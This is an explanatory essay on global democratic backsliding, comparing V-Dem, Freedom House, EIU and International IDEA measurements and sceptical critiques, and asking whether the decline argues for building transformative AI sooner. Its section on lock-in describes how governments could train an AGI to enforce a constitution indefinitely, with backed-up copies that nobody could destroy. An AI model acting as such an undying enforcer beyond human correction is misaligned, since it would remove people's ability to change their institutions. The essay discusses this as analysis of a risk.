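# Global democratic backsliding and what it implies for when to build advanced AI

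## What democratic backsliding is and why it enters the debate on AI timing

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of a democracy's institutions by the people in power. Several large datasets show democracy declining worldwide since the mid-2000s, although some political scientists doubt that the decline is large or that it appears outside expert ratings. The debate on AI timing includes the question of whether a worldwide decline of democracy is a reason to want very powerful AI to arrive sooner.

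The argument for building advanced AI sooner is that sufficiently powerful AI may let the governments in power when it arrives fix their institutions and values in place for a very long time. If governments are getting worse every year, the argument goes, waiting would give that ability to worse governments.

The argument depends mostly on the idea that advanced AI could fix institutions in place. In ordinary politics, a bad government does harm while it lasts, and its successors can undo part of the harm. One bad decade would therefore count for roughly a tenth of how we judge a century. But if institutions become fixed in the middle of that decade, the rest of the century will resemble it, even if democracy would otherwise have recovered soon afterwards. The date when institutions become fixed therefore matters much more than the date of most inventions.

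### What counts as a democracy

Political scientists use "democracy" in thinner and thicker senses, which explains some of the disagreement over the size of the decline. Adam Przeworski gave the best-known thin definition in 1991, describing democracy as a system in which parties lose elections. The test is whether a government that loses the vote leaves office. Many autocrats fail it even though they hold elections and allow an opposition on the ballot. In the Gambia in 2016, for example, President Yahya Jammeh lost an election, refused to accept the result, and went into exile only after neighbouring countries intervened militarily.

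Elections of this kind depend on certain freedoms, because an opposition that cannot organise or reach voters will lose even without fraud. The political scientist Robert Dahl therefore listed a wider set of requirements, which he called "polyarchy": universal suffrage, elected officials who really govern, clean elections, free expression, independent sources of information and freedom of association. Most researchers now call a country that meets these requirements an electoral democracy.

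In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe a liberal democracy as an electoral democracy that also has effective legislative and judicial checks on the executive and a rule of law that protects everyone's civil liberties equally. V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project based at the University of Gothenburg, publishes the report yearly and asks thousands of scholars and country experts to score governments. V-Dem also divides autocracies into electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections without a fair contest, and closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the chief executive or the legislature.

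### Backsliding and autocratization

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) gives the usual definition of backsliding as the "state-led debilitation or elimination" of any political institution that sustains an existing democracy. Bermeo admits that this is very broad. Those responsible may be presidents, monarchs or army officers, so the term covers a military coup against an elected government as well as a slow campaign against the courts.

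The methods of democratic backsliding have changed since the Cold War. Bermeo found fewer open-ended military coups, less crude fraud on election day, and fewer "self-coups", in which an elected leader suspends the constitution in one stroke. Most successful coups now come with a promise of new elections. These "promissory" coups rose from 35 percent of successful coups before 1990 to 85 percent afterwards. Governments that want to tilt an election tend to start long before polling day, by harassing opponents and bending the rules.

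Most people who speak of backsliding now have in mind the method Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement. An elected leader removes the checks on executive power one at a time, by legal means, and can claim a popular mandate for each step. Bermeo's main example is Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. A 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Other laws exposed journalists to prosecution for covering subjects the authorities considered controversial.

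Backsliding through legal means is hard to measure. A coup has a clear date, but when a government weakens democracy through a series of laws, each passed by a vote or a lawful decree, there is no obvious day on which democracy ended. Well-informed observers may also disagree about how much harm any one law did. As more backsliding takes this form, measuring it depends more on judgment.

Lührmann and Lindberg (2019), in *A third wave of autocratization is here*, proposed a wider term, autocratization, for a substantial decline in how far a country meets the core requirements of electoral democracy in practice. It can happen even in a country that is already an autocracy. To find cases, they looked for a fall of at least 0.1 on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, within a single year or over a connected period. They concede that the cut-off is arbitrary, but they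 chose a fairly demanding one so that random error in the scores would be less likely to produce false cases.

They also objected to the word "backsliding". A dictatorship has no democracy to slide back from, and a country that leaves democracy may end up with a new kind of regime instead of returning to its old one. "Sliding" also sounds accidental, when politicians weaken democracy on purpose. This last objection is a little unfair to Bermeo, who traces "backsliding" to a 1554 pamphlet by the Scottish theologian John Knox and reads it as deliberately turning away from an ideal.

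"Autocratization" is a broader term than "backsliding," which usually refers only to democracies. A count of autocratizing countries includes some that were never democracies or stopped being democracies years earlier, so it is always larger than the number of democracies in decline. Some scholars, however, apply "backsliding" to every kind of regime.

Whichever word people choose, it tends to cover three changes that are quite unlike one another.

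A liberal democracy can lose its checks on executive power and remain an electoral democracy. The current example is the United States, which Nord and colleagues no longer classified as a liberal democracy at the end of 2025, for the first time in over fifty years. The main reason was that constraints on the president had weakened, while their scores for its elections held steady.

A democracy can also become an autocracy. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, rated Thailand free until the army overthrew the elected government in 2006. The army kept its promise to hold elections, and allies of the ousted prime minister won them in December 2007. In May 2014 the army seized power again, this time without promising a vote.

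An autocracy can become harsher. In 1989, Omar al-Bashir led a military coup in Sudan that, in Lührmann and Lindberg's classification, replaced an electoral autocracy with one of the worst closed dictatorships in Africa.

A fall in the global average of democracy scores does not show whether countries have lost courts and legislatures that restrain presidents or elections that can remove them. The average can fall by the same amount because of a decline in the United States, where people can still vote their government out, or in Thailand, where they lost that power in 2014. It can also fall because of a decline in Sudan, where, on this classification, people never fully had that power and the 1989 coup did not change the number of democracies in the world. This is a serious gap for the argument about AI, because a government that has to face voters in two years is in a very different position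 from one that never will.

### The third wave and the democratic recession

The decline follows the largest expansion of democracy on record. The political scientist Samuel Huntington called that expansion the "third wave" of democratization, after a long wave that began in the nineteenth century and a short one around the end of the Second World War. He dated the third wave from Portugal's Carnation Revolution of 1974, when army officers overthrew a dictatorship and elections followed. Spain and Greece democratized soon after, then much of Latin America, and after 1989 most of Eastern Europe and parts of Africa and Asia. The share of countries that were closed autocracies fell from about half in 1980 to 12 percent by 2017.

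Democracy worldwide peaked around the 2000s, though the exact year depends on how countries are weighted. V-Dem's world average democracy score was highest in 2012 if every country counts equally, in 2003 if countries are weighted by population, and in 2000 if they are weighted by the size of their economies.

Larry Diamond, a political scientist at Stanford University, gave the slump its most familiar name in a 2015 article, "Facing Up to the Democratic Recession". Diamond's thesis was that the spread of democracy had stopped in about 2006 and that a mild but long decline had set in, with breakdowns of democracy becoming more frequent and established democracies performing poorly. Others objected at once. As Lührmann and Lindberg recount, the global measures had at that point merely levelled off, and the older democracies did not look to be in distress. (Lührmann and Lindberg also use "democratic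 recession" in a narrower sense, for a decline inside a single democracy. Diamond's sense, a worldwide slump, is the common one.)

Some of the scholars who did most to define democratic backsliding were calmer about it than the headlines were. Bermeo thought the shift from military coups to legal manoeuvres reflected democracy's slow progress, because would-be autocrats now had to appear democratic. Lührmann and Lindberg announced a "third wave of autocratization" but wrote in the same abstract that panic was not warranted, because the declines were still mild and the share of democracies was close to its record high. Lindberg has since edited V-Dem's 2026 report, whose subtitle is a question about whether the democratic era is unravelling. Tomini (2021) would drop the image of a wave, because it explains little and autocratization deserves study whether or not a third wave exists. This advice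 is also useful for thinking about AI, because anyone who pictures the decline as a wave has partly assumed that it will reverse.

### Transformative AI and lock-in

Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *The future of AI*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that forecasts AI progress, treats "transformative AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as names for roughly the same threshold. However, "transformative" describes an effect on the world, whereas definitions of AGI usually describe what a system can do.

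The writer Nate Silver ranks technologies by their impact on society, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that AI specialists surveyed in April and May 2026 gave AI, on average, a 24 percent chance of ranking at level 9 by 2040 and an 11 percent chance of ranking at level 10. Together, these forecasts imply about a one in three chance that AI's impact will at least match that of agriculture by 2040.

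Lock-in is a state in which institutions or values become very hard to change for a very long time. Past regimes have wanted this but failed to achieve it because rulers die, their heirs have other ideas, new technology upsets the balance of power, and the officials who enforce the founding rules gradually depart from them. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of a longer paper on lasting effects, explains how AI could remove these causes of change.

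Decision-makers could write a constitution, train an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and give that AGI the power to do so. They would store copies of the AGI in several places so that nobody could easily destroy them all. Because later systems would learn and change as they work, the original would be reloaded from time to time to check whether its successors still hold to the original goals. The summary compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and letting them settle what the American constitution means.

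Other mechanisms would limit how much people and their values change. Digital minds do not age, and medicine might stop human ageing as well, so old age would no longer force a ruler to be replaced. Most new minds would probably be artificial, and their makers would choose their preferences. People might even alter themselves so that they could never lose a conviction. Once all the major technologies exist, new inventions would also no longer disrupt established powers.

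One reader objected to Forethought that several such undying institutions with conflicting values might fight, or evolve through competition, so that nothing would stay fixed. The summary's partial answer is that if defence is much easier than attack, as it may be between star systems, each party can hold what it started with indefinitely. Lock-in would then not need a single world ruler, but it would need the military balance to favour defenders permanently, and nobody can know today whether it will. The author is moderately confident, putting the chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) begins within ten years at over one in three, and thinks the mechanisms are likely enough to be worth steering.

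An AGI could enforce a constitution with free elections and independent courts as faithfully as it could enforce one-party rule. The state of democracy when AGI arrives is therefore relevant to the debate about when to build it.

### When it might arrive

Forecasts in late 2026 of when advanced AI will arrive range from a few years to some decades. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 27, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at above 50 percent. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts it at around 20 percent, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

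Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how long a feedback loop in AI research would last. If the stock of computer chips stayed fixed and AI systems did the research, better systems would find ways to use the same chips more efficiently, which would produce still better systems. Kokotajlo expects this loop to run a long way once AI has taken over AI research, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. Erdil thinks the evidence is not strong enough to expect many rounds before the loop stops.

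The panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expects AGI later. Its median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, expect it in 2047. These dates may be too late. The same experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. A new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

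How much democratic decline is at stake depends on which forecast is correct. If Kokotajlo is right, many of the governments that would receive transformative AI are already in office, and a delay of a year or two would change little about them. If the date is nearer 2050, the wait is about as long as the time since 2003, when the population-weighted level of democracy peaked. That was long enough for a worldwide expansion of democracy to turn into a decline.

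## Ratings by experts: what V-Dem, Freedom House and other indices report

Nearly every figure for the worldwide decline of democracy comes from expert judgment. Someone who knows Peru or Hungary well picks answers to a list of questions about that country, and an organisation turns thousands of these answers into scores. V-Dem and Freedom House publish the best-known scores each year. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), part of the same group as *The Economist*, and International IDEA, an intergovernmental institute that supports democracy, also publish annual scores.

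All four indices put democracy well below its peak, but they differ on whether it is still falling. The size of the fall also depends heavily on how one combines the countries. V-Dem's data show a loss of a tenth by one method and more than a third by another.

### How a score is made

V-Dem asks its experts narrow questions, such as how far the government tries to censor newspapers and broadcasters. Experts answer this one on a five-point scale, from 0 (direct and routine censorship) to 4 (the government hardly ever tries to censor). Scales like this are ordinal, meaning that a 3 is better than a 2, but the step from 2 to 3 may differ in size from the step from 0 to 1.

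Usually about five experts answer each question for each country and year. A statistical model combines their answers into one estimate, adjusting for experts who grade more harshly than others. It also gives each estimate a confidence interval, a range that is wider when the experts disagree. V-Dem's own staff record more straightforward facts, such as who has the right to vote. Nord and colleagues report that more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts have taken part, and that the data cover 202 countries and territories, some back to 1789.

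From these estimates V-Dem builds two intermediate scores, each running from 0 to 1. The electoral score follows Dahl's list of requirements, and the liberal score covers what a liberal democracy needs beyond them, such as courts that can restrain the executive. V-Dem's codebook combines the two into its main score, the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI), with this formula:

LDI = ¼E + ¼L + ½(E × L)

Here L is the liberal score, and E is the electoral score raised to the power 1.585, which turns 0.5 into one third. Because the formula multiplies E by L, the liberal score counts for more where elections are sound. If the liberal score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 in a country with an electoral score of 0.8, its LDI drops from about 0.72 to 0.54, even though its elections haven't changed. In a country with an electoral score of 0.3, the same fall lowers the LDI by only about 0.10. That seems sensible,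 since judges can protect people less where nobody can vote the ruler out. But it makes the LDI especially sensitive to the loss of checks on power in democracies that keep their elections.

Freedom House uses fewer questions and more discussion. Its analysts score each country out of 100 on 25 indicators worth up to four points each, ten for political rights and fifteen for civil liberties. Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline, These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit* (2026) tracks these indicators over two decades. The analysts propose scores and defend them at review meetings with Freedom House staff and outside advisers until the group agrees. Freedom House uses the totals to classify each country as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Because the meetings settle any disagreement, the published scores have no margin of error, and readers cannot tell whether the group agreed on a score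 at once or argued over it at length.

The EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) covers 167 countries and territories. EIU analysts answer sixty questions, partly using opinion surveys, in five categories: elections, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties. A country's overall score, out of ten, is the average of its five category scores. Countries above eight are "full democracies", those between six and eight "flawed democracies", those between four and six "hybrid regimes" and those below four "authoritarian", as The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025* explains. V-Dem's LDI does not score political culture or how well a government functions, so the two indices can move in different directions without either being wrong.

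International IDEA compiles its scores mostly from existing datasets, above all V-Dem's. Because the two indices rely largely on the same experts' ratings, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent indices would be.

### What the latest editions report

By V-Dem's count, the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, compared with a peak of 95 democracies in 2016. The changes within each group have been larger. Liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31, while electoral democracies rose from 46 to 56, largely because some liberal democracies declined into that category. Closed autocracies, which do not hold even unfair elections, rose from 22 in 2019 to 35. They now contain 28 percent of the world's people, slightly more than all the democracies together.

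V-Dem also counts the countries that are becoming more or less democratic, still using Lührmann and Lindberg's 0.1 threshold. An episode of autocratization begins when a country's electoral score falls by about 0.01 in a year, and it ends once the score recovers or stays flat for four years. By this method, 44 countries were autocratizing in 2025 and 18 were democratizing. Twenty years earlier, 12 were autocratizing and 27 were democratizing. The 44 autocratizing countries have 41 percent of the world's population, a record. The 18 democratizing countries have 5 percent, and more than half of those people live in Brazil.

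Freedom of expression has declined the most. Nord and colleagues found that it was worse in 2025 than in 2015 in 44 countries (a different set from the 44 autocratizers) and better in 11. Between 1990 and 2000, it worsened in five countries and improved in 52. The most widespread single change since 2015 was more government censorship of the media, followed by tighter limits on academic and cultural expression, in 41 countries. The quality of elections worsened in only 22 countries and improved in seven. This fits Bermeo's argument that leaders now tilt elections long before polling day.

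This both weakens and strengthens the AI argument. Most of the damage is to freedoms that a new government could restore, and voters in many of these countries can still elect one. But an opposition that cannot reach voters is less likely to win, so a decline in free expression may be an early stage of losing free elections as well.

Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Freedom declined in 54 countries during the year and improved in 35. Today 21 percent of people live in Free countries, down from 46 percent two decades ago. Nearly all of the 25 indicators have fallen over that time. The global averages for media freedom, personal expression and due process fell most, by 15, 17 and 15 percent respectively. V-Dem and Freedom House use different experts and procedures, so their agreement that free speech has fared worst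 is stronger corroboration than International IDEA could add.

"Twenty consecutive years of decline" means that in each of those years, more countries lost points than gained them. This count doesn't measure the size of the decline, because a country that lost a single point counts as much as Guinea-Bissau, which lost eight in 2025 after a military takeover.

Freedom House rated 87 countries Free in 2005 and rates 88 Free now, and 76 of the original 87 stayed Free throughout. The losses came mainly among the 59 countries that were Partly Free in 2005, of which 19 have become Not Free and only 9 have become Free. If long-established democracies end up controlling advanced AI, this record is much more reassuring than the fall from 46 to 21 percent suggests.

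International IDEA reported in September 2026 that more countries had declined than improved for the eleventh year running, the longest run since its records began in 1975. Its *Global Democracy Report* (2026) also puts credible elections at a 30-year low and judicial independence at a 36-year low. Around 57 percent of countries declined on at least one key indicator between 2020 and 2025.

The last figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a country with many indicators has many chances to slip on one of them. If each country had twenty indicators, and each indicator had a one-in-twenty chance of a random fall over five years, about 64 percent of countries would show at least one fall. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy 2026* (2026) gives a more measured summary in its preface, reporting that across all indicators and countries, 81 percent showed no change, which Secretary-General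 Kevin Casas-Zamora calls "a story of stagnation, not transformation".

Unlike the other indices, the EIU's shows a slight improvement. According to figures in The Common Sense, its world average rose from 5.17 in 2024 to 5.19 in 2025, after eight years of decline. Almost three quarters of countries improved or held steady. The EIU concludes that the "democracy recession" is ending, with the United States as the glaring exception.

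That conclusion relies heavily on a rise of only 0.02 points out of ten. The average is still almost 0.4 points below its level in the mid-2010s, so at best it has stopped falling. Some of the improvement also has little to do with people's ability to choose and restrain their government. The EIU attributes gains in Iraq, Lebanon and Syria to better security and working institutions after conflict, and says these have not led to broad democratization.

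The EIU's figure of almost three quarters nearly matches Freedom House's results, though the EIU's description is more optimistic. Freedom House covers 195 countries, so if 54 of them declined in 2025, 72 percent improved or stayed the same. Most countries do not change much in any one year, even during a long decline.

They often agree on individual countries too. Guinea-Bissau had the largest fall of the year on both indices, and Gabon and Bolivia were among the largest risers on both. But V-Dem and the EIU disagree about Latin America. The EIU reports the region's first improvement after nine years of decline and lists Argentina among the five countries that gained most. V-Dem classifies Argentina as autocratizing, and Nord and colleagues cite it, along with Mexico, as a reason the region is starting to decline again. Averaging the two ratings would not show whether Argentina became more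 or less democratic in 2025.

V-Dem's data contain a hint that the worst may be over, as the number of autocratizing countries has fallen from a peak of 50 in 2021 to 44. Nord and colleagues mention this with some reluctance, for good reasons. In Russia and Türkiye, autocratization stopped because they had become stable autocracies. The count for the latest year also tends to be revised upward, since a country whose score has fallen by 0.07 joins the list only if its score keeps falling. Ten countries joined the list in 2025 alone. The number of democratizing countries has stayed at about 18 to 20 for fifteen years, so even if the decline has slowed, there is no sign yet of a recovery.

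Another index, the BTI from Germany's Bertelsmann Foundation, leaves out most long-established democracies. BTI (2026) finds continuing decline, with political participation rights and the rule of law clearly worsening worldwide.

### How weighting sets the size of the fall

A world average depends on how much weight each country gets. V-Dem publishes averages of the LDI under several weightings, which produce very different results from the same country scores. The 2025 levels below are calculated from the peaks and percentage falls that Nord and colleagues report.

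| Each country counts | Peak | Fall by 2025 | Level in 2025 | Back to the level of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | about 0.37 | 1995 |
| by population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | about 0.27 | 1978 |
| by GDP | 0.60 in 2000 | over 36% | about 0.38 | lowest in over 50 years |

(V-Dem also weights countries by territory, which takes the world back to 1989.)

The rules give such different results because a few very large countries have declined. When V-Dem's 179 countries count equally, each makes up about half a percent of the average, so a fall of 0.1 in any one of them lowers it by less than 0.001. When countries count by population, a rise in Timor-Leste barely changes the average, but a fall of 0.1 in India, which has about 17 percent of the world's people, lowers it by 0.017, roughly thirty times as much as when countries count equally.

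Nord and colleagues prefer to weight by population. They argue that democracy is rule by the people, so the amount of democracy in the world depends on how many people have it. They do not think that progress in the Seychelles makes up for decline in India. Weighting by population is hard to dispute as a description of how people live, just as it would make little sense to measure world poverty by giving Luxembourg and Nigeria the same weight.

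However, one reason to distrust the weighted figure is that each country's score comes from a handful of experts, who may be too harsh or too generous. Their errors partly cancel out across 179 countries, but India and China together make up about a third of the population-weighted average, so an error in either country's score stays in the result.

The fall of 10 percent is also more informative than the fall of 30 percent for someone asking whether something such as social media or economic stagnation is undermining democracies in general. That person wants to know how many separate countries have become less democratic, and India is one country with one political history, however many people live there.

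Weighting can even produce a decline when no government has changed. Suppose a dictatorship with a score of 0.05 grows from 5 to 20 percent of the world economy, while the rest of the world stays at an average of 0.63. The GDP-weighted average falls from 0.60 to 0.51, although every country has exactly the institutions it had before. China's growth since 2000 must account for part of the fall in V-Dem's GDP-weighted figure. (The sharp drop between 2024 and 2025 came from the United States.)

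The GDP-weighted figure still has some use. In 2000, the average dollar of output came from a country with a democracy score of 0.60, while the average country scored roughly 0.4. Today the two figures are almost the same, so by this measure rich democracies have lost the large lead in economic power they once had.

For the debate on AI timing, that may matter more than the experience of the average citizen, because the governments with most influence over advanced AI will probably be those with the money and industry to build it. GDP weighting comes closest to measuring how democratic those governments are, although any worldwide average includes well over a hundred countries that are unlikely to have much influence.

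From peak to 2025, the average LDI fell by about 0.003 a year with countries counted equally, 0.005 weighted by population and 0.009 weighted by GDP. If the decline continued at that pace, delaying advanced AI by five years would mean building it when the average was roughly 0.016 to 0.043 lower. Canada and the United States currently differ by 0.17, according to V-Dem scores reprinted in Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy*. On these numbers, it matters much more whether Canada or the United States leads in AI than whether AI arrives five years sooner or later. The past pace is a poor guide if the decline speeds up or reverses.

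The choice of index makes less difference than the choice between weighting by country and weighting by population. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022), which Bastian Herre updated in April 2026, uses V-Dem's electoral index, without the separate score for checks on power. The average across countries fell from 0.53 in 2012 to 0.48, or 9 percent, while the population-weighted average fell from 0.49 to 0.38, or 22 percent.

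The average person has therefore lost proportionally less electoral democracy than liberal democracy, and began losing it later. The population-weighted LDI peaked in 2003, and the electoral index in 2012. Courts, legislatures and civil liberties seem to have weakened before elections did, at least in the large countries. This inference rests on only two averages, and the histories of particular countries are better evidence for it.

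### Borderline countries, India and the United States

V-Dem counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, but some countries score so close to the dividing line that their classification is uncertain. Based on V-Dem's confidence intervals, 13 of the democracies, including Kenya, Malaysia and Nigeria, might be autocracies, and eight of the autocracies, including Indonesia, Mexico and Zambia, might be democracies. The true number of democracies could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 95.

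The top of that range equals the record that V-Dem reported for 2016. Someone determined to deny any fall in the number of democracies could just about do so. But all eight borderline autocracies would have to be democracies and all thirteen borderline democracies would have to be sound, which is unlikely. (The 2016 figure had doubtful cases of its own.)

The doubtful cases matter more because some of these countries have large populations. Indonesia has 274 million people and Mexico has 127 million, according to Our World in Data, and together they make up about 5 percent of humanity. If V-Dem had classified just those two as democracies, the share of people living in autocracies would be about 69 percent instead of 74.

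India has affected the headline numbers more than any other country. Freedom House changed India from Free to Partly Free in its 2021 edition, which covered events in 2020, as the country's score fell from 71 to 67 out of 100. A four-point loss is noticeable but not extraordinary, since Tanzania lost seven points in 2025.

India's downgrade moved about 1.4 billion people, 17 percent of the world's 8.2 billion, out of the Free category at once. The share of people living in Free countries has fallen by 25 percentage points in two decades, and India accounts for about two thirds of that fall. If India had stayed just above the threshold for Free, about 38 percent of people would now live in Free countries, and the fall since 2005 would be about 8 points.

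V-Dem's totals depend on India in much the same way. Our World in Data reports that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025. India's population equals about four fifths of that 1.7 billion drop. V-Dem downgraded India mainly because its media and civil society became less free, but also because its election authority became less independent and its elections less fair.

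Still, every index that Our World in Data examined shows India becoming less democratic. The indices disagree about whether it is still a democracy. V-Dem classifies India as an electoral autocracy and does not treat it as a borderline case. The Lexical Index, which is based mainly on whether a country holds contested multiparty elections, still counts it as a democracy. The BTI notes that India's dominant party has lost its majority, which tends not to happen to parties that fully control elections.

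India can reasonably be considered a democracy still under Przeworski's thin definition, which requires only that governments can lose elections. Even if it is, it has become less free. But in that case the fall from 46 to 21 percent is a poor measure of how fast the world is changing, since most of the fall comes from the reclassification of India alone.

V-Dem reclassified the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy. The country has 343 million people, about 4 percent of the world's population. The share of people worldwide who live in liberal democracies is now 7 percent, and it would be about 11 percent without that reclassification. In Western Europe and North America, the share fell from 82 to 42 percent in one year.

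V-Dem marks the United States as a borderline case because its confidence interval reaches into the higher category, so it may still be a liberal democracy. Britain has the same mark. Although the American category is uncertain, V-Dem's evidence supports a large and real drop in the country's LDI, from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. India's Freedom House score, by contrast, changed only modestly but produced a huge change in the world total.

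Other indices recorded a much smaller decline for the United States. Freedom House lowered the country's score by three points to 81 and still rates it Free. The EIU lowered its score by 0.2 on a ten-point scale and still calls the country a flawed democracy, as it has since 2016. As a share of each scale, the decline was 18 percent for V-Dem, 3 percent for Freedom House and 2 percent for the EIU.

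Part of the gap comes from V-Dem's formula, which heavily penalises the loss of checks on power in a country whose elections are sound. Part may come from the raters' judgments, since the EIU thought the American courts had held up in 2025 and limited the damage. Three careful organisations gave answers for the same year that differed by a factor of six or more, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to know how democratic the likely home of advanced AI is.

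### Whether the fall is larger than the error

Some political scientists doubt that the world has seen a wave of autocratization at all. The most persistent is Svend-Erik Skaaning of Aarhus University, who is himself one of V-Dem's project managers. In *Waves of autocratization and democratization* (2020), he criticised how Lührmann and Lindberg had identified their "third wave".

Lührmann and Lindberg defined autocratization as a matter of degree, so Skaaning wanted to count every movement, up or down, not only those past the threshold they set. Skaaning also objected that their rules for identifying declines did not match their rules for identifying improvements. A method that detects declines more readily than improvements will show a decline even when the world is only fluctuating.

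Skaaning also questioned how Lührmann and Lindberg defined a wave. They dated the current one from 1994, because from about then the number of democratizing countries was shrinking while the number of autocratizing countries grew. But for many years after 1994, far more countries were still moving towards democracy than away from it. Skaaning thought it more natural to date the wave from when autocratizing countries outnumbered democratizing ones. In V-Dem's current data, that first happens in 2012, 18 years after Lührmann and Lindberg's starting date.

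The start date matters for forecasts because a trend that has lasted thirty years seems more likely to continue for another ten than one that has lasted thirteen. More broadly, Skaaning (2022) argued in *To what extent is democracy in decline worldwide?* that presenting the same evidence differently leads to different conclusions, and asked people who discuss these trends to be more cautious.

Tomini (2021), in *Don't think of a wave!*, makes the opposite complaint, that V-Dem's threshold is too low. Tomini would count a case as autocratization only when a country moves from one type of regime to another, such as from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy, and would check each case by studying the country closely. Otherwise, Tomini argues, researchers fill their lists with false alarms, for example by treating the mere arrival of a populist government as a step towards autocracy. The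 list of 44 countries would grow under Skaaning's rule and shrink under Tomini's.

*Conceptualizing and measuring autocratization episodes* (Pelke and Croissant, 2021) compared 26 ways of identifying autocratization between 1900 and 2019, using data from V-Dem, Freedom House and Polity, an older American index. The results differed widely. Pelke and Croissant still recommended something close to V-Dem's current method, a threshold of 10 percent applied to its electoral or liberal index, because those scores are fine-grained and come with estimates of error. V-Dem's count of 44 autocratizing countries therefore rests on one defensible method among many, and is not the same kind of fact as the number of countries that held an election.

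The averages do not depend on a rule for what counts as an episode, so they are the better place to look for a decline that survives these objections. When Skaaning wrote in 2020, sceptics had a strong point. The average across countries, each counted equally, had fallen only slightly from its peak. The fall was within V-Dem's margin of error, so random disagreement among the experts could have produced it.

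That objection has weakened. According to Nord and colleagues, the fall in the country average has been statistically significant at the 95 percent level since 2020. V-Dem recalculates its whole series every year as new experts join, and earlier versions still put the fall within the margin of error, so the sceptics did not necessarily misread the data they had. Six more years of data have made the decline clearer, even on the measure least favourable to finding one.

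The fall on that measure is still small, about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Statistical significance means only that chance is an unlikely explanation. It also accounts for only one kind of error, which comes from experts disagreeing with one another. If experts worldwide had become gloomier at the same time, perhaps from reading the same news, they would have rated every country lower, and V-Dem's margins of error would not change.

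## Counts of observable events: lost elections, term limits and jailed journalists

Counting events that anyone would record in the same way is one way to check whether experts have simply become gloomier. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) counted lost elections, evaded term limits, jailed journalists and much else, and found almost no worldwide decline in democracy up to about 2020. The article drew enough replies to fill a special issue of the journal that published it.

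Little and Meng call such indicators "objective", meaning that several qualified people with the same information would reach the same answer. The winner's vote share in a presidential election meets this standard, but V-Dem's question about whether an election was "free and fair" does not, because it requires experts to judge matters on which well-informed people can disagree, such as whether any irregularities were "largely unintentional". On a typical V-Dem question, the experts rating a country differ from their group's average by nearly one point on a four- or five-point scale.

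V-Dem's statistical model adjusts for experts who rate more harshly than others, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same from year to year. It therefore cannot distinguish a real decline in democracy from experts becoming stricter together. Researchers can address this problem by testing the experts directly or by using indicators that require little judgment.

### Elections, constitutions and the press

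Little and Meng start from Przeworski's thin definition of democracy as a system in which governments lose elections and leave office. Banning opposition parties, controlling the media and packing the election commission all help a government avoid losing, so the rate at which governments lose should reflect all of these methods. It is also the measure closest to the worry about AI, which is that voters might never be able to remove a government.

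The election data come from NELDA (National Elections Across Democracy and Autocracy), which covers 1945 to 2020. For each country and year, the measure takes the latest election, if it was no more than six years old, and records whether the ruling party lost. The average rate of losses rose between 1980 and 2000 and has shown no clear trend since. This recent pattern is the same whether or not the election could remove the chief executive. Governments almost never lost elections in the early nineteenth century, but by the 2000s they lost about a third of them.

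In the World Bank's Database of Political Institutions (DPI), the winner's share of the vote in presidential elections generally fell between 1980 and 2020, and so did the largest party's share of seats in legislatures. The average time that ruling parties have been in power has risen, but this is because of a few very durable parties, such as the Communist parties of China and Vietnam. When Little and Meng capped each party's time in office at 20 years, the increase disappeared.

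One of the DPI's figures is less encouraging. The share of countries where the executive controls every lawmaking chamber fell from over 70 percent before the 1990s, but then rose slightly, to about 55 percent around 2010. The rise might be backsliding, but it might also be ordinary politics, since presidents gain and lose control of legislatures in healthy democracies too.

Blatant violations of electoral rules became rare in the 1990s and have stayed rare. Little and Meng built an index of whether several parties could legally compete and whether voters had a choice on the ballot. Its world average rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 during that decade and then levelled off. Suspended elections and opposition boycotts have not become more common in the past twenty years either.

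Constitutional rules show a similar pattern. After the Cold War, many more countries adopted term limits and rules for replacing or dismissing a leader. Since then the share with term limits has stayed flat, while the other rules have spread a little further. Leaders can ignore such rules, so Little and Meng also used a record of what happened when leaders reached their term limit. This happened 234 times between 2000 and 2018. Leaders made a serious attempt to stay in 60 of those cases (26 percent) and succeeded in 34 (15 percent of all cases).

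The attempts show no clear trend over time, and they peaked in 2006, before most scholars were paying attention to backsliding. All 60 took place in authoritarian or hybrid regimes, which is reassuring about established democracies, but a leader can weaken the courts and the press long before reaching a term limit.

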